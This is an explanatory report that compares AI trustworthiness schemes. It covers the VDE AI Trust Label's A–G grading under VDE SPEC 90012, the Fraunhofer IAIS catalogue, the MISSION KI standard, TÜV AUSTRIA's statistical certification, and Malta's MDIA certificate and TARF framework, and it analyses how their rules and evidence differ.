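# The VDE AI Trust Label compared with other AI certification and label schemes

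## How the VDE AI Trust Label grades a product

The VDE AI Trust Label is a voluntary German scheme for describing how trustworthy an AI product is. It rates the product from A (best) to G (worst) on five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. The German electrical engineering association VDE published the rating rules in April 2022 as VDE SPEC 90012. Other schemes with a similar purpose include Germany's MISSION KI quality standard, Malta's state certification, Denmark's D-seal for companies and Singapore's AI Verify testing toolkit. The schemes differ in what is assessed, who assesses it and whether a product can fail.

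A standard is a written set of requirements or measuring rules for a product or process. A developer can often declare that its own product meets a standard, which is called self-assessment. In third-party certification, an independent accredited body checks the product and issues a certificate. *FactSheets* (2018), which proposes suppliers' declarations for AI services, gives an example of both from American consumer law. Manufacturers may in many cases declare their own compliance, but makers of children's products must use an accepted laboratory. A label is a short mark that shows buyers the result, and it can rest on either kind of check. In *Operationalising Trust* (2023), Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the development of VDE's label, explains that for this label the standard defines the metric, the label communicates the outcome, and an audit or certificate proves that the outcome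 is justified.

VDE dates from 1893 and says its AI work covers research, standardisation, testing, certification and consulting. A VDE SPEC is less than a full standard. A consortium writes it and doesn't have to include every group with a stake in the subject.

The label is also separate from the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview illustrates these with examples. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. It places its strictest duties on the next level, high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The third level carries transparency duties, and the Act leaves systems with minimal or no risk unregulated. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing (2025, updated October 2026), most high-risk rules apply from 2 December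 2027, and those for AI inside already regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The law presumes that a high-risk system complies if it conforms to a harmonised standard, which is one whose reference is published in the EU's Official Journal. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. VDE SPEC 90012 is not a harmonised standard, so good ratings on the label create no presumption of compliance.

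### From an ethics report to a specification

By 2020 organisations had published well over a hundred guidelines on AI ethics. Most named similar values, but few explained how anyone could check them. To address this, VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the AI Ethics Impact Group, which had seventeen authors from computer science, philosophy, engineering and the social sciences. *From Principles to Practice* (2020), the group's report, proposed a label modelled on the energy label for household appliances, with a letter grade for each value on a scale of five to seven steps. The group chose six values after comparing published principles: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. Hallensleben later showed a tally of 21 such documents, in which privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared 17 times.

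The 2020 design also included a risk matrix, which sorts uses of AI by how much harm a system could do and how far the people affected depend on its decision. The same recommendation algorithm ranks low when it picks clothing advertisements but high when it controls access to medicines or therapies. The matrix has five classes, from class 0, where no rating is necessary, to class 4, where regulators should permit no AI. The AI Ethics Impact Group expected regulators to use the letter grades and the matrix together, for example by requiring at least a B on every value for systems in class 2.

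*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), published as VDE SPEC 90012 V1.0 and dated 25 April 2022, kept the earlier report's letter grades but not its matrix. Hauschke was the lead author and Hildebrandt the co-author. Representatives of Bosch and the Digital Trust Forum initiated the work. Seventeen other experts came from BASF, Siemens, SAP, the testing company TÜV Süd, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the universities of Tübingen and Darmstadt, the Steinbeis institute and the think tank iRights.Lab. Ten of them worked for the four companies, and the list includes no consumer association or regulator. VDE published no draft beforehand. Seven people who wrote the earlier report also worked on the specification. It renamed "justice" as "fairness" and made environmental sustainability, which previously had its own grade,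 one of three criteria under fairness.

### The VCIO model

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The scheme uses these four levels to turn an abstract value into questions with graded answers. Indicator T3.2 illustrates the process.

The value here is transparency, which nobody can observe directly. The consortium therefore broke it down into four criteria: documentation of the data sets, documentation of how the system operates, intelligibility, and access for people outside the authorities. Intelligibility (T3) has four indicators, and T3.2 concerns the degree of explainability that the product offers. Each possible answer is an observable, a description of a state of affairs with a letter attached. In paraphrase, the answers for T3.2 are these:

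| Grade | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| A | An interface gives details of the system and its decisions, and a person can follow the model's whole logic |
| B | The same interface, but a person can follow only the reasons for a particular output |
| C | The interface brings out the most important features and roughly how they interact |
| D | Ways of interpreting the model exist, but only experts can use them, after the fact |
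| E | Experts must first adapt the methods of interpretation to the individual model |
| F | The model is comprehensible only in theory |
| G | Nobody knows a way of interpreting the model |

Not every indicator uses all seven steps. An organisation's compliance with data protection law, for example, can be rated only A or G.

Moving from one level to the next requires judgement, not just deduction. The AI Ethics Impact Group illustrated this with a lake. People who drink from it and people who fish in it both want good water quality, but a low phosphate level suits the drinkers better than the fish, so the choice of criterion favours one group. Choosing the indicators and wording each grade involve similar choices, so the letters rest on negotiated judgements at every level.

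The tables of V1.0 contain 15 criteria and 53 indicators:

| Value | Criteria | Indicators | What the criteria cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 4 | 12 | Data sets, system documentation, intelligibility, access |
| Accountability | 3 | 11 | Records over the life cycle, feedback channels, human oversight |
| Privacy | 3 | 8 | Compliance with data protection law, protection of personal data, consent and information |
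| Fairness | 3 | 12 | Fairness in development, working conditions, ecological impact |
| Reliability | 2 | 10 | Robustness by design, robustness in operation |

### From 53 answers to five letters

The assessor converts each letter into a whole-number score, from 0 for A to 6 for G. The score of a criterion is the average of its indicators' scores, rounded to a whole number. The score of a value is the average of its criteria's scores, rounded again and converted back into a letter. The assessor does not combine the five values into one grade.

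In Hauschke and Hildebrandt's example, a criterion has two indicators, one with an A (scored 0) and one with a B (scored 1). The average is 0.5, which rounds to 1, so the criterion gets a B. The rule is to round "to the next integer", which could mean the nearest whole number or the next one up. Both readings give a B here, but three As and a B average 0.25, which gives an A if rounded to the nearest whole number and a B if rounded up.

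Some indicators, called anchors, can override the average. A negative anchor is a necessary condition, so a G on it gives the whole criterion a G and the calculation stops there. A positive anchor is a sufficient condition, so an A on it gives the whole criterion an A. Any other grade on either kind of anchor counts as an ordinary score. Anchors apply only when indicators are combined into criteria, not when criteria are combined into values.

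An assessor can skip some indicators if they do not apply to the product, and then divides by the number of indicators that remain. For instance, several questions on human oversight assume that the human operator has a particular role, and the assessor can skip them if the operator's role is different. If two indicators are alternative ways to achieve the same aim, only the better result counts.

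If a system contains several models or data sets that would earn different grades on an indicator, the lowest grade applies. The supplier of a component can also grade it on the relevant indicators (a "partial label" in the specification), and the company that builds the component into a product may reuse those grades without checking them again.

The consortium used anchors much less in the V1.0 tables than the rules allow. It marked one positive anchor, P2.1, on the anonymity of the data, and no negative anchors. If the provider can justify the claim that the data set contains no personal data, the criterion on protecting personal data gets an A, whatever the answers on extracting data from the model or on defences against attack. In 2023 Hallensleben gave documentation of the data's origin as an example of a negative anchor, with the two neighbouring indicators depending on it, but in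 V1.0 that indicator is an ordinary score.

A product can get a C for privacy even if its provider does not comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The privacy criterion P1 has a single indicator, which covers GDPR compliance, so the product gets a G on P1, which counts as 6. If it gets an A, which counts as 0, on the other two privacy criteria, the average is (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, and the label shows a C.

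This case could arise because P1 is about the organisation, not the product. A firm could break the law in handling its customers' records and still sell an AI product built on data from machines. The buyer would see only the C, which a lawful provider with mediocre answers throughout could also receive. Marking P1 as a negative anchor would not help, because the criterion already gets a G, and that G is lost one level up, where there are no anchors.

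Weighting criteria equally has a similar effect on the fairness grade. The criterion on fairness during development has seven indicators, including the definition of fairness, the metrics for tracking it and the analysis of the data for bias. It counts for a third of the grade, as much as the criterion on ecological impact, which has three indicators. Before rounding, the bias analysis therefore makes up 1/21 of the fairness grade, while the disposal of electronic waste makes up 1/9. A product with a G on every indicator of fairness during development and an A on working conditions and ecological impact would also get a C for fairness.

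The AI Ethics Impact Group's 2020 report had advised against averaging. It compared two methods. School marks are averaged, so a good test makes up for a bad one. Water quality ratings use minimum requirements, so a bad phosphate level lowers the rating whatever the salt level is. The group recommended the second method for combining indicators within a value because it considered all the indicators necessary. For example, a provider that looks for bias but does nothing about it has achieved no more than one that never looked. The group conceded that a provider has little reason to improve one indicator while another holds the grade down, and it suggested rewarding such improvements with a plus sign. Hauschke and Hildebrandt justify averaging the criteria by their equal significance, but the 2020 group drew the opposite conclusion from much the same premise about indicators.

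### Why there are five letters and no pass mark

The label grades how far a product fulfils each value but sets no level that the product must reach. The designers chose this mainly because, they argue, the right level depends on the use. Software that estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend gets the same letters whether a court uses it in a parole hearing or a social service uses it to plan support after release, but the letters it ought to get may well differ between the two. Hallensleben said in an interview with Strehlitz (2022), in *Trust in AI*, that the specification was meant to make such values measurable, and that how fair or transparent a system must be depends on the application and on political decisions. Lawmakers could still set a minimum for a particular purpose, and a bank could set its own when it buys software for credit applications. A year later Hallensleben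 called the acceptable level "a political decision, taken differently in every jurisdiction".

The label keeps its five letters separate because values can conflict. More openness about a system may mean less privacy for the people in its data, and a hospital and a factory may weigh the two differently. With separate letters, a buyer can choose a product that is stronger on privacy over one that is stronger on transparency. A single grade would fix the balance between them in advance. *Evaluation methods and frameworks* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2024) compares the scheme to the Nutri-Score on food and describes an overall rating for the entire system, which V1.0 does not have. The OECD's *AI Trust Standard & Label* catalogue entry correctly describes a separate rating for each characteristic.

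These are good reasons not to set one pass mark for every product, but they do less to justify the averages. Providers covered by the GDPR must comply with it even in low-risk applications. The separate letters were also supposed to let buyers weigh strengths against weaknesses themselves, but averaging lets strengths offset weaknesses within each value.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt state that the label's description of a product is independent of the risk the product poses, and that companies, users or public bodies may set minimum levels themselves. The 2020 design included a risk matrix that would have helped them decide how high to set those levels. V1.0 leaves the matrix out, so a buyer who has only its tables must work out alone whether a D for reliability is tolerable in their case.

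### What counts as evidence

Most of the 53 indicators are about documents and processes. Has the provider recorded where the data came from? Is there a channel for complaints? Does a report on energy use exist, and who can read it? Only a handful of indicators call for tests:

- P2.3, on attacks that try to extract information, requires penetration tests for an A or a B.
- R1.3, on the quality of development, requires live testing for an A or a B and accepts virtual testing for a C or a D. For an A the tests must also cover foreseeable situations outside the conditions for which the provider designed the system.
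- R2.1, on robustness in operation, ranges from continuous monitoring and testing over the full range of use (A) to occasional testing (F).
- A3.4, on handing control to a human operator, grades how thoroughly the provider has tested the handover.
- T3.3 and T3.4, on explanations for users and for affected people, name tests with those groups as one way of gathering feedback.

Even here, the grade depends mostly on whether someone ran the test and how much it covered. No indicator sets a maximum error rate or a minimum accuracy. For R1.3, the provider must document and justify its performance metrics but doesn't need a particular score on them to get an A. The only numerical thresholds in the tables are for the share of renewable energy in the data centres used for development.

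The AI Ethics Impact Group held that requirements on the system itself are easier to verify and compare, while requirements on the process suit cases where people disagree about what a value demands. It wanted a mixture of the two because it feared that process requirements alone would invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. V1.0 is still a mixture, since indicators such as T3.2 describe the model rather than its documentation. But it relies much more on process requirements, and a well-organised provider can get many good grades on these without showing how well the product performs.

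It therefore matters who fills in the answers. V1.0 explains how to calculate the letters and states that they can form the basis for a trust label, but it does not specify who may assess a product, what proof they must see, who awards the label or who can withdraw it. In 2020 the AI Ethics Impact Group tentatively proposed that an independent body would have to confirm grades A to D, while manufacturers could declare E to G themselves. By 2023 Hallensleben was presenting a different plan, in which a company would join an "AI Trust Alliance", register its product, and then either declare its own grades or hire an approved certification body. The alliance would list the product in a public database. It was still under construction at that point.

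VDE still offers version 1.0 free of charge. There is also an independent audit called AIQ, and the MISSION KI standard for low-risk AI, which reuses the VCIO model but adds a minimum level for the product.

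## Schemes that test a product against a required level

VDE's label leaves buyers to decide whether a grade is good enough. In a scheme with a required level, the minimum is set beforehand, and a product that falls short of it fails. This takes more work than a graded description because someone has to choose the level and the evidence has to be strong enough to support a pass or a fail.

Three schemes from Germany and Austria test products against a required level, each demanding stricter evidence than the one before it. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute for data analysis and AI, publishes a catalogue that helps developers and auditors set targets for each application. The MISSION KI standard compares a provider's documented ratings with a minimum. TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection and certification company, requires statistical tests of the system on fresh samples.

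### Targets for each application

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out the IAIS catalogue, which first appeared in German in July 2021 and runs to about 160 pages. Its six dimensions are fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. These divide into 19 risk areas. Reliability has five, including errors on ordinary inputs and robustness against disturbed or manipulated ones.

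The assessor first rates the protection need for each dimension as low, medium or high, based on how much harm a malfunction could do. Dimensions with a low need are not assessed further, so an industrial application that processes no personal data and barely affects people can skip the fairness assessment. Reliability always has a medium or high need. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if errors didn't matter at all, a program that produced random outputs could replace the AI.

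For the remaining dimensions, the assessment continues as follows:

1. The developer or assessor analyses the risks in each risk area and states objectives, which describe when the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. They choose criteria for checking the objectives, with a metric and a target range wherever possible.
3. The developer documents the measures against each risk. These can concern the data, the AI component, the software around it or its operation. Depending on the measure, the evidence is a written explanation, a test report, a description of a process or a combination of these.
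4. The assessor compares the evidence with the criteria, records any gaps, and weighs them first within each dimension and then across all six.

The catalogue contains no fixed thresholds, because a threshold that suits one application would be too lenient or too strict for another. In machine translation, for example, the BLEU score measures how closely the output matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. A wrong output also matters less in software that suggests how to complete a handwritten word than in software that verifies signatures on contracts. To measure fairness, the assessor must first choose between several competing definitions.

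VDE's label gives a product the same letters whatever its use, but an assessor using the IAIS method must know the use before starting. The IAIS method also puts more weight on test results, which the assessor compares with a target, a step VDE's label doesn't include. Poretschkin and colleagues make a related criticism of the AI Ethics Impact Group's 2020 proposal, on which VDE's label builds. They write that the proposal makes quality visible to end users but lacks a detailed analysis of the application from a computer science perspective.

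The weak point is that a developer who applies the catalogue alone could choose a target that the system already meets. The catalogue requires a justification for every target, but this helps only if a competent outsider reads the justification. Poretschkin and colleagues accept test results from the developer, though they note that an assessor's own tests give more assurance.

A missed criterion doesn't automatically lead to failure either. The assessor may accept a gap if it is within reasonable limits and the developer can plausibly show that it results from an unavoidable trade-off, such as losing some accuracy to make the system fairer. The outcome therefore rests on an expert's reasoned judgement, and two experts could disagree about the same file.

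The catalogue is a guideline for developers and auditors, not a seal, and Fraunhofer IAIS offers it free of charge on its *AI Assessment Catalog* page. A company that follows it produces structured documentation, which an independent body could use as the basis for a certificate.

### Pass or fail for low-risk systems

The MISSION KI standard adds a pass mark to a similar analysis. MISSION KI, a German federal initiative led by acatech, the National Academy of Science and Engineering, ran from May 2023 to December 2025. acatech's *MISSION KI* page puts the federal funding at €32.5 million, which also paid for work on data sharing and support for start-ups. VDE worked on the standard with Fraunhofer IAIS, the consulting firm PwC Germany, the TÜV AI.Lab and the AI Quality & Testing Hub, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). The partners planned a voluntary test seal when work on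 testing began in November 2023. In November 2025 they presented a voluntary standard and a digital testing portal, which are used to produce a test report.

The standard is for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, particularly those from start-ups and smaller companies. The Act requires no official assessment of such systems, so their providers have none to show to customers or investors.

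According to the OECD's *MISSION KI* catalogue entry, the standard has six quality dimensions: reliability, transparency, non-discrimination, human oversight, data handling and protection against AI-specific attacks. The entry names three main sources for the test criteria: VDE SPEC 90012, the IAIS catalogue and AIC4. VDE SPEC 90012 supplied the VCIO model, and the IAIS catalogue's protection needs analysis closely resembles the standard's. AIC4 is a set of audit criteria for AI cloud services from the BSI, Germany's federal agency for information security, and covers only AI-specific risks. According to the BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, a customer usually also needs an audit report under the agency's C5 catalogue, which covers conventional IT security.

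An assessment under the MISSION KI standard has five steps:

1. The provider describes the use case, including the system's purpose, components, interfaces and operating conditions.
2. The provider works out the protection needs, usually as high, moderate or low. In a system that optimises power distribution, non-discrimination matters little because the decisions rest on technical data. Transparency matters a great deal, since operators and regulators must be able to check why the system distributed power as it did. As in the IAIS catalogue, reliability always counts.
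3. The provider rates the system on each observable from A to D, where D means that it does not meet the requirement. The ratings depend on matters such as which analyses the provider has carried out, which measures it has put in place and, where relevant, whether it has explicitly accepted the remaining risk.
4. The provider backs the ratings with documents and technical tests. An outside body can validate them, but this is optional.
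5. The provider compares the ratings with the minimum for each protection need. A high need, for example, requires an A.

The result is a pass or a fail, but the OECD entry describes the verdict as a plausibility check. A pass means that the documented measures appear appropriate for the protection needs. The standard does not quantify the remaining risk, so a pass doesn't show a buyer how often the product makes mistakes. According to VDE, the final report shows the degree of compliance and where the system could improve, so a buyer can learn more from it than from the verdict alone.

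A pass applies only to the version that the provider assessed. It lapses if the system's purpose changes, if outside conditions change materially (for example, because the incoming data no longer resembles the earlier data), or if someone significantly modifies the system. The standard gives guidance on monitoring for these changes, but in a self-assessment the provider itself has to notice them and withdraw the claim.

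To help companies with the procedure, VDE offers a workshop, support with the protection needs analysis and the ratings, and a jointly written report (*Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). This may well make a self-assessment more careful, but the assessment is still not independent, because VDE helps produce the result.

#### One weak criterion under two rules

The OECD entry is inconsistent about whether the minimum applies to each criterion or to each dimension. According to its description of the November 2025 standard, every criterion must reach the level that its protection need implies. In a later passage, apparently written while the standard was still in development, an overall rating for each of the six dimensions is compared with the target. The rule for each criterion is more likely to be current, since it appears in the description of the finished standard.

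The choice matters for a product that scores very low on one criterion. Non-discrimination has three criteria: avoiding unjustified bias, accessibility, and stakeholder participation. Suppose the required level is B, and a product gets a D on bias and an A on the other two. If each criterion must reach a B, the product fails.

Now suppose the assessor averages the criteria, as VDE's label does, and counts A as 0, B as 1, C as 2 and D as 3. One D and two As average (3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1, so the dimension gets a B and the product passes.

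If the required level is A, the D would pull the average below it, but a smaller shortfall might not. The dimension on data has four criteria, so three As and a B would average to an A if the assessor rounds to the nearest grade. A rule for whole dimensions could use the lowest rating instead of the average. Even the stricter rule may miss some weaknesses, because the rating of each criterion already combines several indicators.

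### Statistical tests of performance

TÜV AUSTRIA's Trusted AI scheme requires numerical evidence that the system works. The company has developed its audit catalogue since 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz, and other partners joined later. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes the catalogue's second edition, which has three pillars: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional requirements are the core and cover a system from the definition of its task through data collection and testing to operation.

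The provider must first define the application domain in a way that makes statistical testing possible. The definition covers the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs, and how to draw independent samples. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the effect of sampling with a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If the system judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, its accuracy will be about 80% on a random sample from production but only 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. To reach 80% on the second sample, it would also have to judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly. An accuracy figure therefore means little to a buyer who doesn't know how the testers chose the sample.

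The provider then derives minimum performance requirements from the business purpose, legal obligations and a risk analysis, ideally before development starts. For example, the system might have to make the right decision in at least 99% of cases. Other requirements can concern discrimination or resistance to attacks. Some properties, such as whether a person can intervene in time, can't be expressed as a number, so the auditors assess them qualitatively.

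The test then assumes that the system is not good enough, and the data must provide strong evidence against this. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, the minimum accuracy is 90% and a system gets 94 of 100 samples right. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time, which is above the usual limit of 5%, so the evidence is too weak. If the system gets 188 of 200 right, which is also 94%, that chance falls to about 3% and the system passes.

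The same reasoning applies to error rates. Suppose that a system's error rate must be below 5% and that an auditor tests 300 fresh samples. Ten errors give an observed rate of 3.3%, which is below the limit. However, the one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, is about 5.6%, so the test does not show that the system meets the requirement. To show that at this confidence level, the auditor would have to find no more than eight errors.

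| Errors | Samples | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Shows a rate below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3.3% | 5.6% | No |
| 8 | 300 | 2.7% | 4.8% | Yes |
| 6 | 300 | 2.0% | 3.9% | Yes |
| 20 | 600 | 3.3% | 4.8% | Yes |

The test is strict enough that a system with a true error rate of 3.3%, which meets the requirement, has only about a one in three chance of passing with 300 samples. The provider can raise that chance by testing more samples, as the last row shows, but someone has to establish the right answer for each one, which in drug development can mean a laboratory experiment per sample.

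#### What the auditors found

The calculation is valid only if the samples are independent of the training data. Otherwise there may be data leakage, where the model has had access in training to information that it won't have in real use, and its test results look better than they should. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors met developers who had processed a whole data set before splitting it into training and test data, and others who had put images from the same video into both.

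Schweighofer and colleagues also cite a well-known model, published in 2017, for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers randomly divided 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, so images of the same patient could end up in both the training and test data. The model learned to recognise features of individual patients. When the developers later kept each patient's images together, its performance fell.

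The auditors found other mismatches between how systems were tested and how they would be used. One system was intended for use across Europe, but its developers trained and tested it only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Some developers simulated difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real images. Others used test sets that were too small, or ignored systematic errors in unusual cases because the overall score seemed sufficient. A provider that made any of these mistakes could truthfully document that it had tested its system and got good results. This is a strong argument for examining the test itself, which many of the process indicators in VDE's label don't require.

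Schweighofer and colleagues consider it an illusion that performance tests could settle every question about a complex system, so the auditors also examine its design, its data and the plans for operating it.

#### Keeping the certificate

TÜV AUSTRIA's *Solution* page describes a document audit with interviews, followed by a technical inspection of the models and their protection against manipulation. After issuing a certificate, the company conducts a monitoring audit every year and requires recertification after three years.

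If the provider changes the model in the meantime, it will generally lose the certificate, because the test results apply only to the model the auditors tested. Repeating the test for every new version gives the provider more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a provider submits ten versions, all with a true error rate exactly at the limit, and the auditors test each on new samples with a 5% risk of a false pass. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

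Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to keep the overall risk at 5%. The first tests each version at the full 5% level until one fails, after which no later version can pass. The second gives each version a share of the 5% in advance and adds the previous version's allowance if that version passed. They describe the handling of retrained models as ongoing research.

The certificate has limits even for an unchanged model. The scheme is not accredited, and it does not replace the conformity assessment under the AI Act. The provider also derives the minimum performance from its own purpose and the risk it is willing to bear, although the auditors check how it did so. A certificate is worth less if the system only has to be right 90% of the time rather than 99%, so a buyer needs to see the requirement as well as the certificate.

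### Other TÜV schemes

The TÜV bodies are separate companies, and their AI schemes examine different things. TÜV SÜD has a test mark for low-risk AI, with a different test programme for each type of application. The programmes cover areas such as energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety. The first applications include automatic sliding doors that use AI to save energy and mobile robots that coordinate their routes inside factories.

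TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* ("tested AI application", 2025) is closer to an audit of documents and processes. Its public requirements draw on the AI Act and on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company must have a policy on its use of AI, an assessment of the likely effects on people, technical documentation and proof that it handles personal data lawfully. It must also define procedures for testing the system and for responding when results deviate. The public requirements include no minimum accuracy or maximum error rate. A product can fail, for instance if it involves a practice that the AI Act bans, but passing gives a buyer a different kind of assurance from passing a test like TÜV AUSTRIA's.

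### General-purpose and generative systems

A statistical test needs a known range of inputs and a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and scratch detection has both. Nobody can describe the full range of requests to a general-purpose assistant that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions, so testers cannot draw a random sample from it. Its answers are also harder to mark as right or wrong, because two very different letters may both be good. TÜV AUSTRIA currently certifies only supervised learning models, which learn from examples with known answers. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and Schweighofer and colleagues leave those without a specific intended use to future work.

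A product that uses such a model may still have a narrow task. If a company has a language model sort incoming emails between five departments, an auditor could in principle draw a sample of emails and count the errors, much as with the metal parts. Leakage would be harder to rule out, because the company usually can't inspect the data on which the supplier trained the model. Testing on emails written after the training ended would avoid most of that problem. If the supplier updated the model, the earlier test results would no longer apply.

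The MISSION KI procedure can cover more systems, since it requires a described use case and suitable evidence but no random sample. A customer service chatbot could undergo the procedure if it stays below the high-risk threshold. A general-purpose assistant fits less well. The same wrong answer may be harmless to one user and dangerous to another, so the assistant's protection need is hard to determine.

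The IAIS method is flexible about metrics and allows qualitative criteria where no number fits, which helps with generated text. But it too requires a clearly defined application, and it normally assumes that the application contains a single AI component. An assessor can examine several components separately, but the catalogue does not cover how they interact, which is a serious gap for products that chain several models. Most of the VDE label's indicators concern documents and processes, so the label avoids many of these difficulties, but a buyer learns little from its letter ratings about how often a chatbot gives a wrong answer.

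## State certificates, company seals and testing toolkits

A European technical report on assessing AI, summarised on iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* page, distinguishes between assessments of products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and persons. TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate covers one model, which the company's auditors have tested. Malta's state scheme covers a product and the people who control it, and Denmark's D-seal covers a company. Singapore's AI Verify gives developers software for testing their own models.

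### Malta's 2019 certificate for AI

The Maltese government set up the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) in 2018, mainly to regulate blockchain and similar technologies. A year later, MDIA extended its voluntary certification to AI, creating what it described as the world's first national AI certification programme. It set out the procedure in its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019), which it published for consultation. "Innovative Technology Arrangement" is the term in Maltese law for the kinds of software that MDIA can certify. MDIA defined AI broadly, including expert systems and simple clustering methods as well as neural networks.

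An application had four steps:

1. The applicant submitted a business model, a detailed description of the system called a Blueprint, and questionnaires on the people in control, including every shareholder with more than 25%. It also appointed a technical administrator registered with MDIA, who had to be able to intervene if the system caused a user a material loss or broke the law.
2. MDIA reviewed the file. If satisfied, it sent a Letter of Intent, which could list problems that the applicant had to solve before certification.
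3. The applicant hired a systems auditor from MDIA's public register. MDIA checked that the auditor was competent to judge this particular system before the audit could begin.
4. MDIA read the auditor's report, checked that the applicant had solved the listed problems, and decided whether to issue a certificate, which was valid for two years.

A system that was not yet in use, or had been running for less than six months, needed a Type 1 audit, and any other system needed a Type 2 audit. According to MDIA's later guidelines, a Type 1 audit covers the design and implementation of the safeguards, while a Type 2 audit also covers how well they worked over a period. A newly launched system had its first Type 2 audit about six months after going live. All certified systems then had a Type 2 audit every year, so an auditor returned at least once before the certificate expired.

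The auditor compared the system mainly with the applicant's own Blueprint. MDIA wanted the Blueprint to describe the system's purpose, limits, training data, testing strategy and reaction to unexpected inputs. It also asked for the accuracy of the results as a percentage, "if able to compute", but set no minimum. An applicant could therefore truthfully declare a mediocre figure, and the auditor could confirm it. MDIA could still refuse the certificate if it considered the system unfit for its declared purpose.

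Besides meeting the requirements the applicant set, the system had to comply with Malta's ethical AI framework, and the applicant had to justify any exceptions. Ganado Advocates' *Chambers Global Practice Guide* (2025) summarises the framework's four principles as human autonomy, avoidance of harm, fairness, and the ability to understand and challenge what a system does. These are close to the values on VDE's label, but the Maltese scheme did not grade each one separately.

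The holder had to display the certificate in the product, where users could read it, and explain the system's purpose and limits to them in English. If the English text and the program code conflicted, the text prevailed. MDIA could relax the rule on intervention by the technical administrator where the technology made intervention impractical, but this then had to be disclosed in the certificate and the terms of service.

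The rules on later changes suited ordinary software better than AI. Before changing audited software, the holder needed confirmation from a systems auditor that the last audit opinion still held, and similar confirmation from the technical administrator. MDIA also counted new data and training sets as material changes, but its list of changes to report mentioned only software. It is therefore unclear what a holder had to do after retraining the same program on new data, which can change a model's behaviour as much as a software change can.

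### The framework that replaced it

This route now appears to be closed. The OECD's entry, *AI Certification Programme* (2025), marks it as inactive and complete, and MDIA's *Recognitions* page no longer lists a separate certificate for AI. The page does list the Technology Assessment Recognition Framework (TARF), which covers AI, cloud computing, connected devices, blockchain and software in general. The TARF guidelines state that the framework replaces the older audit for blockchain systems but do not mention the one for AI, so the evidence is indirect. TARF itself was still open to applications in April 2026, according to a Maltese government service page, *The Technology Assessment Recognition Framework (TARF)*.

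MDIA's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* (2023) guidelines describe four levels:

| Level | Who assesses | Evidence | What MDIA issues | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The applicant | A questionnaire | An acknowledgement of participation | Not specified |
| 1 | An approved technical expert | Depends on the sandbox programme | A mark of credit | Two years |
| 2 | An approved technical expert | Interviews, documents and other evidence | A mark of credit | Two years |
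| 3 | A registered systems auditor | An audit under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance reports | A certification | One year |

A sandbox is a programme in which a developer improves a product over time under outside review. Levels 0 and 1 are open only through specific programmes, while a provider can apply for levels 2 and 3 directly. At those two levels, the provider hires the assessor, and MDIA checks the assessor's competence and makes the final decision. MDIA can give the provider time to fix a serious problem or refuse recognition.

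The assessor examines the provider's safeguards and procedures, called controls, which MDIA groups under accountability, availability, confidentiality, integrity and privacy. These terms come from information security, and some are narrower than they sound. "Integrity", for example, covers whether data are reliable and correct, but not whether a model's conclusions from them are right. Fairness is not one of the five categories, though MDIA publishes its detailed control objectives separately and can add requirements for a particular system.

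At level 2 an applicant may choose as few as one of the five groups, unless MDIA considers the choice inadequate for the product's risks. Two products with a level 2 mark may therefore have passed quite different assessments, so a buyer has to read the scope stated on the mark. At level 3 all five groups normally apply. MDIA warns that recognition is no guarantee against failure and describes it as "proof that a certain level of maturity has been achieved".

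#### The mark for a utilities project

A holder receives a document like MDIA's *Mark of Credit* (2026) for the Smart Utilities AI Pilot Project. MDIA issued it at level 1 to Malta's Ministry for the Environment, Energy and Public Cleanliness on 16 April 2026. The project appears to be the one Ganado Advocates describe, in which AI analyses customers' water and energy use to help the utilities plan generation and maintenance.

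The ministry completed the sandbox process for four control objectives: data privacy and security, change management, organisational structures, and alignment with the ethical AI framework. MDIA judged that any problems found were minor or non-critical. None of the four objectives covers how accurately the system predicts demand or equipment faults. The ethical framework may partly address the quality of the results, but the mark does not report any test or error rate.

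MDIA requires the ministry to link to the mark on its website and, where applicable, to refer to it on the product. The ministry may truthfully say that the project completed a level 1 assessment, but MDIA expressly rules out presenting the mark as a licence or regulatory approval.

The cover gives a validity period of 1 January to 31 December 2026, but the letter inside grants one year from the date of issue, which would run until April 2027. The 2023 guidelines provide for two years at this level. The cover's explicit expiry date is the safest to rely on.

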